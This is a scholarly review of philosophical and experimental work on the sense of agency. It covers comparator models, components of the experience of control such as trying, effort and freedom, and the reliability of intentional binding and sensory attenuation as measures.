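In an experiment by Farrer's group, which Bermúdez describes, people moved a joystick for 70 seconds while watching a virtual hand instead of their own. The experimenters sometimes rotated the virtual hand's movements by 25 or 50 degrees, and told participants that an experimenter's joystick would sometimes be moving it. As the rotation increased, participants became less reliable at judging who was in control. A fading feeling of agency would explain this, but participants could also have noticed that the hand wasn't going where they steered it and inferred from that who was in control. If the result is equally likely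 under both explanations, it isn't evidence for one over the other.

This argument gives us a reason to prefer the simpler hypothesis if nothing else supports the feeling, but it doesn't show that the feeling is absent. Defenders of the feeling think that the contrast between raising an arm and having it raised supports it. The critique also applies only to a feeling that motor comparisons produce, and a feeling could instead come from the person's intention or from a motor signal. Christensen and Grünbaum later argued that a model based on a motor signal is simpler than the comparator model and explains the sense of agency for movements equally well.

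Reddy (2020), in *The Explicit Sense of Agency*, claims that when participants tell experimenters "I did it", they are expressing a judgment, not reporting a feeling. In a typical experiment, they first learn that one key turns the screen red and another turns it blue. Later the wrong colour sometimes appears, and they know that either they or the computer could be responsible. Reddy argues that they can't be certain which it was, so they rely on the rule of thumb that they caused the result if it was the one they expected.

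Reddy's most useful cases are those in which someone presses the wrong key but the right colour appears. The feedback conflicts with the motor prediction, so on the comparator model the person should deny having produced the colour. Reddy reports that people say they produced it anyway. Yet their motor systems do seem to distinguish their own errors from those an experimenter inserts, since people slow down only after their own. This suggests that people's answers don't depend on the information that controls their movements.

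That is a serious problem for using these answers as evidence about the comparator. But the answers may still be reports of feelings, because a feeling could depend on the outcome too. Vision also relies on rules of thumb, for example about where light usually comes from, and people still have visual experiences. The uncertainty that Reddy emphasizes comes from the experiments. Someone making tea at home doesn't have to guess who is pouring the water, so we may learn little about how making tea feels from people's answers in the laboratory.

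Reddy also argues against non-sensory feelings in general, claiming that experience requires a sense organ to interact with an object. This requirement is too strict. Dreams don't seem to meet it, and Bayne lists several other experiences that don't obviously come from the senses, such as déjà vu and having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

### Knowing without a special feeling

If there is no special feeling, people must have some other way of knowing what they are doing. Elizabeth Anscombe proposed in *Intention* (1957) that they know it *without observation*. She compared this with the way a man usually knows that his knee is bent, which doesn't depend on feeling a tingle. As Bermúdez reads her, she must also deny that people know from a feeling that they are acting.

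The comparison is limited because this knowledge of one's limbs depends on bodily signals, even if nobody infers it from a tingle. Ian Waterman lost it when he lost the signals from his limbs. Anscombe could reply that the signals make the knowledge possible without serving as evidence for it.

Bermúdez disagrees with Anscombe about experience but shares her suspicion of a special feeling. He thinks that people's judgments of agency do rest on experience, and that "I feel that I am acting" is a poor reason for judging "I am acting". Evidence should support a conclusion independently, and nobody has described this feeling except in terms of the judgment that it is supposed to support. His *deflationary* account replaces it with four kinds of awareness:

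- of a bodily movement directed at a goal
- of the goal
- of an intention to achieve the goal through the movement
- of being able to control the movement in order to achieve the goal

Bermúdez adds awareness of control to his requirements for awareness of agency because of an experiment by Haggard and Clark. Participants intended to move a finger and produce a tone, but on some trials a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch before they could move it. Intentional binding, which Bermúdez uses as a sign of awareness of agency, occurred only when they moved the finger themselves. He concludes that participants were aware of the movement, the goal and the intention on both kinds of trial, but were aware of control only when they moved the finger themselves. But it is odd to call the twitch a goal-directed movement, since a magnet produced it. If it wasn't goal-directed, participants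 also lacked awareness of a goal-directed movement on those trials, and the experiment doesn't show that awareness of control is needed.

The last item, "awareness of being able to control the movement", has a bigger problem. If the sense of agency is an experience of control, this awareness looks like what Bermúdez set out to explain. He can avoid this circularity by treating it as awareness that one could change the movement, for instance by stopping halfway. That awareness might be only an expectation, and this description is more informative than "I feel that I am acting".

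Even if Bermúdez is right, consciousness still contributes to the sense of agency, because the woman raising her arm has to be aware of the movement, the goal, the intention and her control. But a system with all this awareness would need nothing more to have a sense of agency. Anyone who denied that a system had a sense of agency would have to argue that it wasn't really aware of at least one of these things.

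### A sensation, a thought or a blend?

If there is an experience of acting after all, whether a system without bodily sensation could have it depends on what kind of state the experience is.

The feeling of acting might be a sensation, and the obvious candidate is *proprioception*, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated patients' motor cortex, they made smooth, coordinated movements that looked voluntary, yet they said things like "I didn't do that. You did." Mylopoulos argues that these movements presumably produced the same sensations in the joints and muscles as voluntary ones, so proprioception can't explain why the patients disowned them.

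Chris Frith suggests that the sensations do differ, because the brain dampens the ones it predicts. People rate a touch on their palm as less ticklish when they apply it themselves, and patients with delusions of control don't show this difference. Mylopoulos answers that the brain is dampening the touch here, not the feeling of moving the hand that delivers it. In another experiment, people's own key presses caused every tone, but they judged the tones quieter when they believed they had caused them. So a belief about agency can produce the dampening, which makes it doubtful that the dampening is the source of that belief.

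Bayne proposed in 2011 that people have a separate perceptual system for their own agency, located at the comparator. Mylopoulos objects that the comparator has no sense organ and that its inputs are representations, not physical energy such as light. If that counted as perception, we might also have an arithmetic sense, since we can compare two sums. Bayne calls the proposed system "nonbasic", and this part of the dispute seems to be mostly about the word "sense".

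If the experience is proprioceptive, a system without bodily sensation can't have it. Bayne's proposal is less restrictive. The system would need feedback to compare with its predictions, but this might be the position of a cursor on a screen rather than signals from a limb. Its comparator would also have to produce experiences and not just outputs, and the proposal doesn't explain what makes a comparator do so.

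On Mylopoulos's cognitive account, an intention to act automatically produces a first-personal thought, and this thought gives rise to the experience of acting. She holds that the thought is usually unconscious, so it makes the person aware of acting rather than of thinking. She models this on higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a pain is conscious when the person represents themselves as being in pain, even if they aren't aware of doing so.

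Mylopoulos's model needs more support, because someone who unconsciously believes that their hair is growing doesn't necessarily feel it grow. She has to explain why an unconscious thought about acting is different. She could say that the thought about acting doesn't seem to the person to rest on observation or inference. If that is enough, a system with no bodily sensation could feel that it was acting, provided that it had intentions and formed the right thoughts from them. To feel in *control*, it would also have to monitor how well the action was going, which Mylopoulos thinks is the source of that feeling.

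A case from William James gives some support to the idea that bodily sensation isn't necessary. A patient with an anaesthetized arm closes his eyes and tries to raise it, not knowing that somebody is holding it down. When he opens his eyes, he is surprised that it hasn't moved. John Searle describes this as an experience of trying and failing. Bayne thinks the patient must have experienced himself as raising his arm, or he wouldn't have been surprised. But he could have been surprised simply because he believed his arm was up.

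Shepherd, in *The experience of acting and the structure of consciousness*, gives perception a larger role. He points out that temporarily paralysed people typically experience themselves as trying to act but not as acting. People who have recently lost proprioception also stop experiencing their bodies as moving, and they must train for a long time and rely much more on vision to connect their intentions with their movements. Shepherd concludes that the experience of acting is a rich blend of an agentive element and perception. For example, someone fighting a large trout feels the line tighten as they work the reel, and eases off before it snaps, rather than having separate feelings of trying and of the line tightening. Shepherd allows that the agentive element and perception can be more loosely connected, as when someone throws a rock and watches it hit a distant target.

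The blend would help explain some experiments by Anthony Marcel. Vibration at the elbow misled people about where their arm was, so to reach a target they had to move it in the opposite direction from the one they intended. They did, and 60 to 70% showed no awareness of having done so. Christopher Peacocke took this to show that what people try to do determines what they experience themselves as doing. Shepherd replies that the remaining 30 to 40% noticed something peculiar, so trying can't be the only thing that determines the experience.

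It's unclear how much perception the blend needs. People reported a will to move when researchers stimulated their inferior parietal lobule, an area involved in planning actions. Stronger stimulation gave them the experience of actively moving, although they didn't move. The stimulation may also have produced illusory sensations of movement, in which case the blend still included perception. If it didn't, even people can experience themselves as moving without a sensation of movement.

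If Shepherd is right, a system without bodily sensation might still experience trying and combine that experience with other perceptions, such as seeing a cursor move. But with no perception at all, it could feel at most that it was trying to do something, not that it was doing it.

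## Which components make up the experience of control?

Feeling that one is trying to do something may differ from feeling that one is doing it, so the experience of acting probably has several components. In *The phenomenology of action*, Pacherie (2008) collected thirteen candidates from the literature, including awareness of a goal, a sense of effort, a sense of control and an experience of freedom, without claiming that the list was complete. A system might have some of these components but not others, and whether it felt in control would depend on which ones are essential.

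Suppose a woman cycling on a still day holds a straight line without thinking about it. When a strong crosswind starts, she leans into it and grips the handlebars harder, but the bicycle keeps drifting towards the verge and she has to keep bringing it back. Steering now takes much more effort and she feels less in control, but her sense of being the one who steers hasn't changed.

An imagined ride can't prove that these are three separate experiences, but it would be hard to describe using a theory in which people simply have more or less "agency".

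### Three levels of intention

Pacherie builds her list on a theory of how people plan and control their actions, because she thinks that the processes that control an action are closely connected to those that produce the experience of it. The theory distinguishes three levels of intention:

- A *distal intention* sets an overall goal, such as cycling to a sister's house for lunch. The rider can form it days ahead. Its content is conceptual, so she can check it against her beliefs and her other plans.
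- A *proximal intention* fits the plan to the situation she perceives, such as steering round this pothole now.
- A *motor intention* specifies the movements in full, such as how hard each hand pushes on the handlebars.

A distal intention continues to guide an action after it begins. It keeps the rider on her route and makes her watch for side effects, such as arriving too exhausted to eat. Pacherie suggests that comparators operate at every level, for plans as well as for muscles. If automatic corrections at the motor level fail, control passes to the proximal level, and if deliberate corrections fail too, it passes to the distal level. For example, the rider counters a breeze without noticing, steers consciously in a strong wind, and turns back in a gale.

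Some of the evidence for this comes from an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod in which people drew a line towards a target without seeing their hand, while a screen showed the line veering off at an angle. They corrected for small angles without being aware of it. They started to monitor their movements consciously only when the angle exceeded about 14 degrees, on average, and even then they misjudged where their hand had gone. Further evidence comes from a patient known as DF, who could not tell whether two shapes were the same but turned a card to the correct angle when posting it through a slot. Pacherie takes such findings to suggest that motor intentions are in a format inaccessible to consciousness. If so, much of the control that keeps the bicycle upright never becomes part of the rider's experience, though it may still influence how much agency she feels.

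Distal intentions also affect people's awareness of what they are doing. In an example from the philosopher Kevin Falvey, a man sitting on his couch with a newspaper can truthfully say that he is making bread, because he is waiting for the dough to rise. Nothing in his immediate behaviour shows this, so he must know it from his plan. The rider, too, is aware both of avoiding a pothole and of going to lunch. Pacherie counts this as awareness of the *action*, which she distinguishes from the sense of agency. Patients with delusions of control, for example, are aware of what their hand is doing and deny only that they are doing it.

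Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) later revisited the three-level model in *Intentions*. Pacherie has also become more cautious about basing theories of agency on human intentional action. In the summary of her 2026 book, she warns that doing so makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. The same could be true of the experience of control. A creature with no long-term plans would lack everything that distal intentions contribute to that experience, but it might still feel in control of its next step.

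### Causing, starting and controlling

Pacherie divides the sense of agency itself into senses of intentional causation, initiation and control.

The sense of *intentional causation* can be a feeling that one's intention caused one's action, or that one's movement caused an effect. Intentional binding might reflect the second feeling, if it reflects a feeling at all. But Wohlschläger and his colleagues found that binding isn't limited to people's own actions. Participants pressed a button, or watched another person or a machine press it, and estimated when it went down. Their estimates for their own presses and the other person's were indistinguishable, and both showed binding. So even if binding does indicate a sense of causation, people can't tell from that sense that they were the cause. The psychologist Chris Frith suggests that a patient with delusions of control may have a strong sense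 of causation without any sense of authorship.

The sense of *initiation* is the sense of having started the movement. People report it too early for it to depend on feedback. Haggard and Magno used magnetic pulses to find out where it arises. A pulse over the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, delayed the movement a lot but people's awareness of it much less. A pulse over areas that prepare movements delayed the movement less than the first pulse did, and awareness more. Pacherie concludes that awareness of starting to move arises somewhere between preparing the command and sending it.

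Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) point out in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that someone can start an action without controlling how it goes. If a rider pushes off down a hill and then finds that her brakes have failed, she still feels that she started the ride herself.

The term "sense of control" is ambiguous. In 2007 Pacherie distinguished the feeling of *being* in control, when everything goes as expected, from the feeling of *having to exert* control, when something keeps interfering. A side wind reduces a rider's feeling of being in control and increases her feeling of having to exert it. If an experimenter asked her how much control she felt, she could reasonably answer "very little" or "a great deal", depending on which feeling she thought the question was about.

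### Must control feel difficult?

Pacherie treats these two feelings of control as alternatives, since someone who is already in control doesn't need to exert it. An account published in 2020 instead combines the two as a *sense of efficacy*, the perception that one's action is unfolding as anticipated, and a *sense of effort*, a bodily feeling of difficulty that grows as the action departs from its goal. On this account, neither is enough for a sense of agency, which comes from reducing errors over time and therefore requires some errors to reduce.

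This account fits the rider in the wind, who repeatedly drifts and corrects her course. It also explains why she could lose her sense of agency in two opposite ways. The wind would seem to be steering if her corrections stopped working, and the bicycle might seem to steer itself if she never had to correct anything.

But the evidence that effort is *necessary* is weak. It relies partly on a game in which people moved a cursor to touch letters scrolling down a screen. Vuorre and Metcalfe found that when the letters moved faster, players reported more effortless flow but less control. This separates flow from control, but it doesn't show that ease reduces control, because faster letters are presumably also harder to catch. Another problem is that people in the drawing experiment didn't notice correcting for small angles, so small corrections don't seem to feel like anything. On a still day,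 the rider makes only small corrections, yet she surely feels in control. Defenders of the 2020 account could plausibly say that unfelt corrections help to *cause* her feeling of control, but then effort is no longer a component of the experience.

### Trying

Shepherd (2016), in *The Experience of Trying*, starts with a single component, an experience as of directing activity towards satisfying an intention. Shepherd thinks someone lifting a heavy weight has this experience as well as feeling tension in the elbow, strain in the muscles and a pull on the wrist, and that it is distinct from these sensations, even taken together. People can have it whether or not they succeed. He finds the same idea in David Hume, who described a man suddenly struck with palsy who tries to move his leg and feels as much power to command it as a healthy man does.

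Trying to do something is different from finding it difficult. Even on a windless day, a rider is trying to keep straight, though it takes hardly any effort.

The main evidence comes from the volunteers whose limbs were temporarily paralysed. When they tried to bend their fingers, they felt the fingers slowly straighten, and trying harder repeatedly produced the same illusion. Shepherd argues that a comparator can't explain this experience of trying, because prediction and feedback don't seem to have matched at all. That seems right for a comparator that signals agency only when the two match. But the volunteers also felt strong effort, so the study separates trying from movement better than from effort.

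Trying may also be a different kind of state from the other components. A feeling of being in control represents how things are and can be inaccurate. According to Searle, the experience of acting is instead an intention of a certain kind. It specifies what is to happen, so if someone tries to raise their arm and it doesn't rise, they have failed rather than made a mistake. Bayne discusses this view and several alternatives, including the view that some experiences of acting are raw feelings that represent nothing. He finds that alternative most convincing for the experience of effort. A person can fail to finish a set of press-ups, but it's unclear what would make their experience of effort inaccurate.

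If trying is an instruction and effort is a raw feeling, a causal representation could supply neither. A representation such as *my press produced that tone* describes something that has happened, and no description, however detailed, is an instruction or a raw feeling. A robot has commands as well as records, so it could have a state that specifies what is to happen, but that state would not be part of its record of what it had caused.

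### Freedom and decisions

Bayne's own list includes experiencing a movement as one's own action, as under one's control, as taking a certain amount of effort, and as freely done. He suspects the full experience is richer, but offers the list as a starting point that even people who doubt that thoughts have a distinctive feel could accept.

Freedom is the hardest component to describe. Some philosophers think that we experience our choices as free in a way that would be impossible if earlier events determined them. Galen Strawson writes of a sense of "radical, absolute, buck-stopping up-to-me-ness". Others say that they experience only an absence of constraint. Bayne doubts that we can easily settle this disagreement. He also raises the possibility that experience can't represent the stronger kind of freedom, because it would have to represent an action as *not* determined by any physical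 fact, and it's unclear how a feeling could represent that absence.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides the experience by what a person controls. *Outcome-level agency* concerns effects in the world, *action-level agency* concerns bodily movement, and *decision-level agency* is the experience of originating a decision and committing to it. Kong argues that researchers have neglected decisions because nearly all their tasks require a movement. If the rider looks at the waves and decides to stay home, she may feel the decision was hers even though she hasn't moved. Kong thinks this level has become more important because generative AI can influence people while they are still making up their minds.

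The proposal fills a gap, but Pacherie's theory already has a place for decisions in the formation of distal intentions. Deciding not to cycle also probably doesn't give someone an experience of *control over their actions*, unless deciding counts as an action, as Kong thinks it does. And the decision level differs from Bayne's freedom. If the rider's employer threatens to sack her unless she delivers a parcel in the gale, she may feel both that she decided to go after weighing it up and that she had no real choice.

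### Choosing, obeying and moving

Several experiments have tried to vary how much choice people have while keeping the movement the same. In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, Barlas and Obhi (2013) had participants press a button whenever they liked and then hear a tone. Participants had seven buttons to choose from, three, or only one. They watched a clock and reported when the press or the tone occurred. Binding was strongest with seven buttons, weaker with three and weakest with one. According to *Social Agency as a continuum*, the experiment isolates choice well because the outcome and its timing stayed the same. But it included no direct question about agency, so we don't know whether participants *felt* more control with seven buttons.

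Choosing which button to press is not essential, since people with one button still showed binding. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* points out that participants in the original binding experiment also had only one key, and proposes that holding an intention and choosing *when* to act may be enough. The results are therefore limited as evidence about decisions, because people in the "no choice" condition still chose when to press.

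In *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding* (Barlas and Kopp, 2018), participants pressed an arrow key, either as instructed or by choosing freely among two, three or four options. They then saw an arrowhead that pointed at random in the same direction or a different one. The amount of choice and the match between key and arrowhead independently affected both intentional binding and ratings of control. So a person's sense of agency seems to depend separately on what happens before the action and what happens after it.

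Choice and outcome can independently affect the experience of control without showing that the experience has two parts. Wind and temperature independently affect how cold a rider feels, but she doesn't have a separate feeling of coldness for each. To show that choice and outcome contribute different components, researchers would need participants who could tell the contributions apart.

Coercion restricts freedom more than a missing button does. Kong cites a 2016 paper by Caspar and colleagues as evidence that coercion can reduce binding even when people carry out the action normally. Pagliari and colleagues describe related work in which people showed less sense of agency when they followed coercive instructions than when they chose freely. People giving the orders also showed less than when they acted for themselves. A lack of freedom might explain the first result but not the second,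 because the commanders weren't under orders, though they didn't make the movement themselves. The same drop in agency may therefore reflect the loss of different components, and a single measure can't show which one is missing. People who obey orders may also want to avoid blame, so their lower ratings might be an excuse.

The ease of choosing seems to matter as well as the opportunity to choose. Pagliari and colleagues describe a *prospective* view, on which people can feel more agency when an action is easier to prepare or select, even before any feedback arrives. This fits the finding that helpful and misleading cues change people's reports of control. It appears to conflict with Barlas and Obhi's result, because choosing among seven buttons should be no easier than pressing the only one available. Freedom and ease may be separate influences that can work against each other, or there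 may be no conflict, because binding and reports of control may measure different things.

Removing the movement has a larger effect than removing the choice, at least on what people report. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment*, a review of research on artificial limbs, concludes that people report no sense of agency when somebody else moves their limb, and that their binding is only weakened. They may imagine making the movement themselves, so these studies don't entirely remove intention.

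### Why no list is settled

| Component | Proponents | Evidence that it can vary separately |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship: this is my action | Bayne | Patients with delusions of control know what their hand is doing but attribute the action to someone else |
| Intentional causation | Pacherie | Binding occurs for another person's presses as well as one's own |
| Initiation | Pacherie | Magnetic pulses delay a movement and the awareness of starting it by different amounts |
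| Being in control, or efficacy | Pacherie; Bayne; the 2020 account | Players of a faster game reported more flow but less control |
| Effort, or having to exert control | Bayne; Pacherie; the 2020 account | Paralysed people feel strong effort without the movement they intend |
| Trying | Shepherd | Paralysed people try to bend a finger and feel it straighten |
| Freedom | Bayne | Coercion reduces binding, though this doesn't measure felt freedom directly |
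| Originating a decision | Kong | Binding increases with the number of options, but people with one option still choose when to act |

Every full list includes some form of control, even the short one in *The Perceptual Sense of Agency* (2025), which defines the sense of agency as the experience of predicting, initiating or controlling actions. If we include Shepherd's experience of trying, the common element is only the experience of directing one's own activity towards something, which doesn't require success. This experience includes authorship, because the activity has to seem like one's own. Effort, freedom and the sense of having made a decision are more controversial.

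The lists differ partly because Pacherie divides the experience by stages of control, Kong by the thing controlled, and Bayne by how an action seems to the person. These divisions overlap, so combining the lists would count some experiences twice. It is also unclear when a list is complete. Shepherd and a colleague published a paper in 2026 on a "feeling of commitment", which may be a new component or may be what Kong means by committing to a decision. More experiments won't help much until researchers agree on whether a component is something that people can notice separately, that varies separately, or that has its own cause in the brain.

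### Do we experience our intentions as causes?

Even philosophers who agree that people experience themselves as agents disagree about the content of that experience. According to what Bayne calls the *causal account*, experiencing a movement as one's action means experiencing one's mental states as causing it. A rider, for example, would experience her intention to stay on the road as turning the handlebars.

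In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, Horgan thinks this misdescribes what acting is like. He says that we normally experience *self as source*. When I raise my hand and make a fist, I experience myself as moving my hand, and no state of mine seems to cause the movement. This differs from wishing that the hand would rise and then finding that it does. It also differs from watching the wish cause the hand to rise, as we might watch one billiard ball move another. Horgan says that either experience would be strange and alienating. Timothy O'Connor and Martine Nida-Rümelin have described their own experience of acting in terms similar to his.

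Horgan's second example may seem alien because he describes someone who *passively* observes a wish at work. Passivity would make almost any action feel strange, so the strangeness may have little to do with causation. A defender of the causal account can say that the rider, while carrying out her intention, experiences it from the inside as causing her movements.

Bayne suggests an argument for the causal account. Suppose our intentions never cause our movements, and God or coincidence makes the two agree. Our experience of acting would then seem misleading, which we could explain if it represented our intentions as causes. But it would be just as misleading if it represented *us* as causes, because we wouldn't be causing our movements either.

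A possible compromise is that we experience ourselves as causes only because we experience our mental states as causes. Similarly, when a dog's barking makes a child run away, we see the dog as frightening the child, but only by barking. Bayne notes a problem with going further and identifying the self with the whole collection of its mental states. Someone resisting a second helping of dessert seems to be struggling against one of their own desires, and it's odd to think of a collection as struggling against one of its members.

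Some philosophers have used the experience of self as source to argue against theories on which an action is a movement caused by mental events. Clarke, in *Agent Causation and the Phenomenology of Agency*, replies that they confuse two claims. Experience may *not present* our actions as effects of mental events without presenting them as *not* effects of mental events. It can be true that water dissolved some sugar even if, more precisely, the water's contact with the sugar dissolved it. If causation by agents works in the same way, the rider can correctly experience herself as turning the handlebars even if, more precisely, her intentions cause them to turn. Clarke claims only that it could work this way, which is enough for his reply as long as experience doesn't also present the agent as a cause that can't be reduced to events. Horgan agrees that experience is compatible with mental states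 causing our actions, but he thinks there is an apparent conflict to explain away, while Clarke denies that there is even an apparent one. Nida-Rümelin has since withdrawn the claim that we experience agents as *causing* their behaviour, and says only that we experience them as bringing it about.

Clarke's reply defends the experience as accurate, but it doesn't show that a causal representation has the right content. In *my press produced that tone*, the cause is an event attributed to me. If people experience themselves as the source, the content should be closer to *I produced that tone by pressing*. The same events may make both true, just as they may for "the water dissolved the sugar" and "contact with the water dissolved the sugar", but a system could represent one without representing the other. Legaspi and Toyoizumi's observer, for example, never represents anyone as having produced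 the press or the tone.

An engineer could change host-17's log so that each entry names the machine, rather than its command, as the cause of the tone, but Horgan would probably say that the new entry still lacks the content of the experience of acting. He holds that a basic kind of content consists entirely in what an experience is like, and that this experience has such content. If he is right, a system without experiences could store the sentence "I produced that tone" but could not represent itself as the source in the way that people do. This would link the sense of agency to consciousness much more strongly than a definition does. But the link depends on a general theory of mental content that many philosophers reject, and Horgan allows that one might raise his problem about agency without accepting all of that theory.

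A functionalist would argue instead that representing the agent, rather than an event, as the cause changes what a system can do, not just how it labels the cause. A system that represents only presses and tones can learn which press makes which tone. A system that represents itself as the source can treat pressing a key, speaking and flipping a light switch as different ways to reach its own goal, and can try another when one fails.

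## What do experiments on the sense of agency measure?

Experimenters can't directly observe whether a person feels like the source of her actions, so they have to infer it from something they can record, such as her answer to a question, her estimate of when a tone sounded, or how strong a touch seemed to her. Her response might come from an experience of control, a judgment she reached by reasoning, or an estimate of cause and effect that her brain made without her being aware of it. A measure that would give the same result in all three cases can't show whether the sense of agency requires consciousness.

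### Reading a clock

Researchers can ask people directly whether they did something, but Haggard finds it hard to think of a convincing control condition for that question. Many researchers therefore use implicit measures, which don't involve asking about agency. The most common is intentional binding, which Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras measured with a clock in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002).

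Nine people watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In one block of 40 trials they pressed a key whenever they liked, then reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed it. In other blocks they judged the time of a tone, of a hand twitch caused by a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, or of the click the stimulator made over a part of the brain where it caused no movement. These blocks provided a baseline, because people misjudge the time of even single events. On average they judged the press to be 6 milliseconds later than it was, and the twitch 83 milliseconds later.

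In the remaining blocks, a tone followed the press, twitch or click after 250 milliseconds, and people judged the time of one of the two events. Subtracting the baseline error from the error in these blocks gives the shift that pairing the events produced. A positive shift means people placed the event later than they did when it occurred alone.

| First event | Shift of first event | Shift of tone | Change in the gap |
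|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary press | +15 ms | −46 ms | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | −27 ms | +31 ms | 58 ms longer |
| Click only | −7 ms | −8 ms | 1 ms shorter |

The difference between the three patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.022), although nine people are few for a measure that so many later studies have relied on. Slower movements don't explain why the press seemed later, since muscle activity began slightly earlier before the key press when a tone was due. In a second experiment, with twelve students, the tone came 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds after the press, and its perceived time shifted towards the press by 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds. When the three delays came in random order, the shift at 250 milliseconds fell to 32, and at the longer delays the tone seemed slightly late. Binding was therefore strongest when the effect came quickly and at a predictable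 time.

These people reported only when they consciously experienced events, and none said whether they felt in control. Haggard and colleagues connect the reported times to agency because they drew together only after voluntary presses, and they speculate that the opposite shift after a twitch may be what it is like to disown an event. However, Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model produces similar shifts by causal inference, and the model has no feelings. So the clock could be measuring an unconscious causal estimate through its effect on conscious timing.

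### What changes the reported times

Moore and Haggard (2008) varied how likely a tone was to follow a press. A less likely tone changed the reported time of a press that was already over, so the reported time can't simply record what people felt while pressing. Money seems to have a similar effect. In *It's Not My Fault*, binding was weaker when an action led to a bad outcome than when it led to a good or neutral one. Perhaps people feel less responsible as soon as they learn of a loss, or perhaps learning of it only affects how they judge time.

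Binding also has two parts, which differ in size and in what affects them. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) combined 75 published studies that used the clock. It found a modest effect size for *action binding*, the perceived shift of the press towards the tone, and a large one for *outcome binding*, the perceived shift of the tone towards the press. Both depended on how voluntary the action was, but outcome binding also depended on which sense detected the outcome, whether the outcome was pleasant and how long it took to arrive. Tanaka and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of 78 studies, summarized in *Influence of arousal on intentional binding*, found that action binding depends more on whether people can control when the outcome occurs, and outcome binding more on whether they can predict it. If so, outcome binding is the larger effect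 but has the weaker connection to control.

Zhao and colleagues also combined 48 brain-imaging studies of agency. They found that the cerebellum and two areas that prepare movements formed a network sensitive to volition. They suggest that this network may contribute to both kinds of binding, while other areas, which responded to pleasantness or delay, might contribute only to outcome binding. These suggestions are reasonable, but the evidence for them is indirect because none of the imaging studies measured binding. The imaging studies are linked to the binding studies only by the factors that affected both brain activity and binding.

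Part of outcome binding may occur because pressing a key changes where on the clock people are attending when the tone sounds. In 2002 Haggard's team considered attention and rejected it, partly because the click produced hardly any shift. *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* reopened the question with a model based on attention alone. The model produced 76 of the 113 milliseconds of outcome binding that participants showed in the first experiment, and 41 of the 94 in the second. The third experiment matched attention between conditions, and outcome binding was no longer statistically significant. The model leaves much of the binding in the first two experiments unexplained, and a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect. Still, it is worrying that outcome binding, the larger part of the binding effect, can shrink so much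 when people attend to the clock differently.

Attention to a clock can't explain binding in experiments that don't use one. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) asked people to reproduce the length of an interval between two events. People reproduced shorter intervals when they had caused the second event themselves. This effect grew as the delay increased from 200 to 1,200 milliseconds, whereas in 2002 it had shrunk with longer delays. In a doctoral thesis on the clock method, Ivanof (2021) found that the size of the clock, the speed of its hand and the instructions about when to act all influence binding, although a person's feeling of control over a tone probably doesn't depend on the size of a clock.

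### Causes that nobody intended

Marc Buehner argued in 2012 that binding comes from causation in general, and that intentional action is just one case of it. He found that people also perceived a shortened interval when a machine caused the second event. On his account, as in Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model, people use what they know about the causal connection to estimate when each event happened. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match what people saw, and when they saw it, between conditions with and without an intentional action, and found that binding was equally strong in both.

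Defenders of intentional binding can accept that causation produces some of the effect and say that intention adds to it. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, people judged the delay between two events to be shorter when they or the experimenter had caused the second event than when the events were unrelated, but the effect was larger when they had caused it themselves. Six-year-olds already showed this pattern. Wohlschläger's group had found no difference in binding between people's own presses and another person's, but Haggard cites a 2022 meta-analysis in which binding occurred for other people's actions but was significantly smaller. He now explains the term "intentional binding" as the difference between voluntary and passive conditions, which allows for some shortening without intention.

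That definition makes the choice of passive condition crucial. When someone else moves a person's finger, that person may be less able to predict when the movement will start, and predictability alone affects binding. *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (2024) argues that earlier comparisons confounded intention with other possible causes of the shortening, and concludes that there is no evidence for a specifically intentional effect. Researchers will probably continue to disagree about whether intention contributes to binding.

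If Buehner is right, a shortened interval indicates that the brain has inferred a causal connection; if his opponents are right, the extra shortening indicates that it has also registered an intention or a motor command. Either could happen without a feeling of control, so resolving this disagreement wouldn't show whether binding measures that feeling. To use binding as such a measure, we would need independent evidence that the two rise and fall together, and so far they often haven't.

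### When the effects seem weaker

The other main implicit measure is *sensory attenuation*, the tendency for the predictable effects of one's own actions to seem weaker than the same events from another source. In *Awareness of somatic events associated with a voluntary action*, a movement triggered a magnetic pulse that made the person's right index finger twitch. People rated the twitch as less intense when it followed a voluntary movement than when it followed a passive one. The two measures agreed, since the same setup also produced binding after voluntary movements and the reverse after passive ones.

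Attenuation does at least change how something feels, but feeling the twitch less strongly isn't the same as feeling that you caused it. Many phones do much the same thing when they subtract the sound of their own loudspeaker from what their microphone picks up, so that callers don't hear an echo. The subtraction is useful whether or not any experience accompanies it.

Binding, attenuation and ratings agree less than we would expect if they all measured one feeling. In 2011, Obhi and Hall had two people share the job of producing a tone. Both showed binding, but only the one who went first reported having caused the tone. When the partner was a computer, people who were told they had caused the tone said so, but didn't show the binding they had shown with a human partner. Binding and reports can therefore each indicate agency when the other doesn't. In a dissertation on actions that set off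 a sequence of events, Muth likewise concludes that the traditional implicit and explicit measures diverge.

### What goes into a rating

Asking people how much control they felt avoids some of these problems, since the question is at least about agency. But Reddy argues that their answers may express a judgment instead of a feeling, and Grünbaum argues that the answers may fit an unconscious comparison just as well. In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, Constant, Salomon and Filevich (2022) asked a narrower question: whether people take account of how reliable their information is when they give these ratings.

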